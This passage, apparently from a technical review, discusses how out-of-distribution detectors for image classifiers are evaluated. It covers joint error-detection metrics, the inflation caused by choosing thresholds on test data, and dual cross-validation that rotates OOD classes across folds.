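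In their main comparison, Li and colleagues predicted errors with the softmax probability and varied the OOD score. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with AUROC in per cent and DS-AURC multiplied by 1,000. The Gram detector checks correlations between features. The numbers in brackets are ranks among 13 scores, leaving out six variants that already add a second quantity to a softmax-based score.

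| OOD score | Near, AUROC | Near, DS-AURC | Far, AUROC | Far, DS-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8 (3) | 202.4 (13) | 79.3 (7) | 367.6 (13) |
| Mahalanobis | 68.1 (12) | 201.8 (11) | 74.2 (10) | 355.1 (10) |
| kNN | 80.5 (5) | 197.3 (1) | 80.9 (2) | 334.7 (5) |
| ViM | 73.4 (10) | 198.4 (4) | 79.1 (8) | 321.1 (2) |
| Gram | 54.4 (13) | 201.1 (10) | 70.7 (13) | 313.1 (1) |

The joint metrics rank the methods very differently. On far-OOD data, Gram moves from last place to first and ViM from eighth to second, while kNN drops from second to fifth. Softmax comes last because combining it with itself adds nothing. An OOD score can do well on these metrics by supplying information that softmax lacks, even if it ranks inputs poorly on its own. Kamoi and Kobayashi found a similar effect when they combined the Mahalanobis distance with ODIN.

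The new ranking is much less meaningful on near-OOD data, because the best and worst scores differ by only about 5 points in 200 on DS-AURC, and all of them have a DS-F1 between 67.4% and 67.7%.

Distance scores gain most on ImageNet. With DeiT-B, a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance alone is slightly worse than softmax alone. Its AURC is 252 on near-OOD data and 99 on far-OOD data, compared with 241 and 98 for softmax. When combined with softmax, it has the lowest DS-AURC of all the OOD scores on both kinds of data, at 226 and 77, and kNN comes second. DS-F1 shows little of this gain. On near-OOD data it is 70.55% with softmax alone and 70.56% with the Mahalanobis distance added, so the two joint metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same system.

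Li and colleagues report that two scores consistently outperform one. When softmax alone is compared with softmax plus a second score, this follows largely from how the metrics are defined. Both metrics are computed with the thresholds that work best on the test data, so the pair cannot do worse than softmax alone, because setting the second threshold low enough to accept every input gives the same result as using one score.

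Li and colleagues avoid this advantage in a separate experiment, where they chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as OOD data and then tested on MNIST. The OOD score is ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing the energy score. The values are *F*<sub>1</sub> in per cent.

| Score | Thresholds chosen on CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.4 | 27.2 |
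| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The combination still beats ReAct alone by 1.1 points. But its score drops by 5.9 points when the thresholds are chosen on the wrong OOD data, so the choice of thresholds affects the result more than the second score does. DS-F1 and DS-AURC don't reflect this loss because they are calculated with the best thresholds.

Both metrics also depend on the mix of inputs. The softmax score has almost the same AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD data, but its DS-F1 is 67% on one and 57% on the other. Much of that difference probably comes from how many OOD images each test contains rather than how hard they are to detect.

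### Choosing the OOD data

Every metric measures a detector's performance only on the OOD data used in the test. OD-test, an evaluation scheme from 2018, therefore uses three datasets: one for the known classes, a second as OOD data for setting up the detector, and a third as OOD data for the final test. A detector that has only learned to recognise the second dataset should do badly on the third. OpenOOD v1.5 also keeps separate OOD classes for tuning. The result can still depend heavily on which datasets are used for setup and for the final test, so one such test is not enough.

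Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, adapt cross-validation to reduce the influence of a single split. Ordinary cross-validation divides a dataset into parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the others. Applied to OOD detection without changes, it would put images of the same OOD class in both training and testing, which matters for detectors that train on examples of OOD data. Their dual version divides the two kinds of data differently:

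1. Divide the images of every ID class evenly among the parts, so that each part contains all ID classes in their usual proportions.
2. Assign each OOD class as a whole to one part.
3. In each round, test on one part, and use only the others for training.

If a dataset with 80 ID classes and 20 OOD classes is split into five parts, each round tests on a fifth of the ID images and on all the images from four OOD classes. A detector that needs OOD examples can train on the other 16 OOD classes.

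Urrea-Castaño and colleagues checked dual cross-validation by first running detectors in many scenarios to establish which of them differ significantly. They then measured how well dual cross-validation found the same differences. The highest agreement was 9.86, on a scale where 10 means it found exactly the same differences.

Rotating the classes matters because many images can't make up for having few classes. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues cite a bound from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate measured on *n* independent examples is within √(log(2/δ)/(2*n*)) of the true rate. For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. But images of one class resemble each other, and a detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If the 20 OOD classes, rather than the images, are treated as the independent examples, the margin for the average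 over classes is 30 percentage points. This is a worst case, but large differences between classes do occur. In the DNA test of Ren and colleagues, the same likelihood ratio detected one new class of bacteria well and another barely better than chance.

Dual cross-validation uses all the available OOD classes, but it can't add any that the dataset lacks. If all the classes come from one collection, they may share its cameras and picture style, so the result is weak evidence about OOD inputs from elsewhere. The method also takes a lot of compute, since using five parts means training each network five times.
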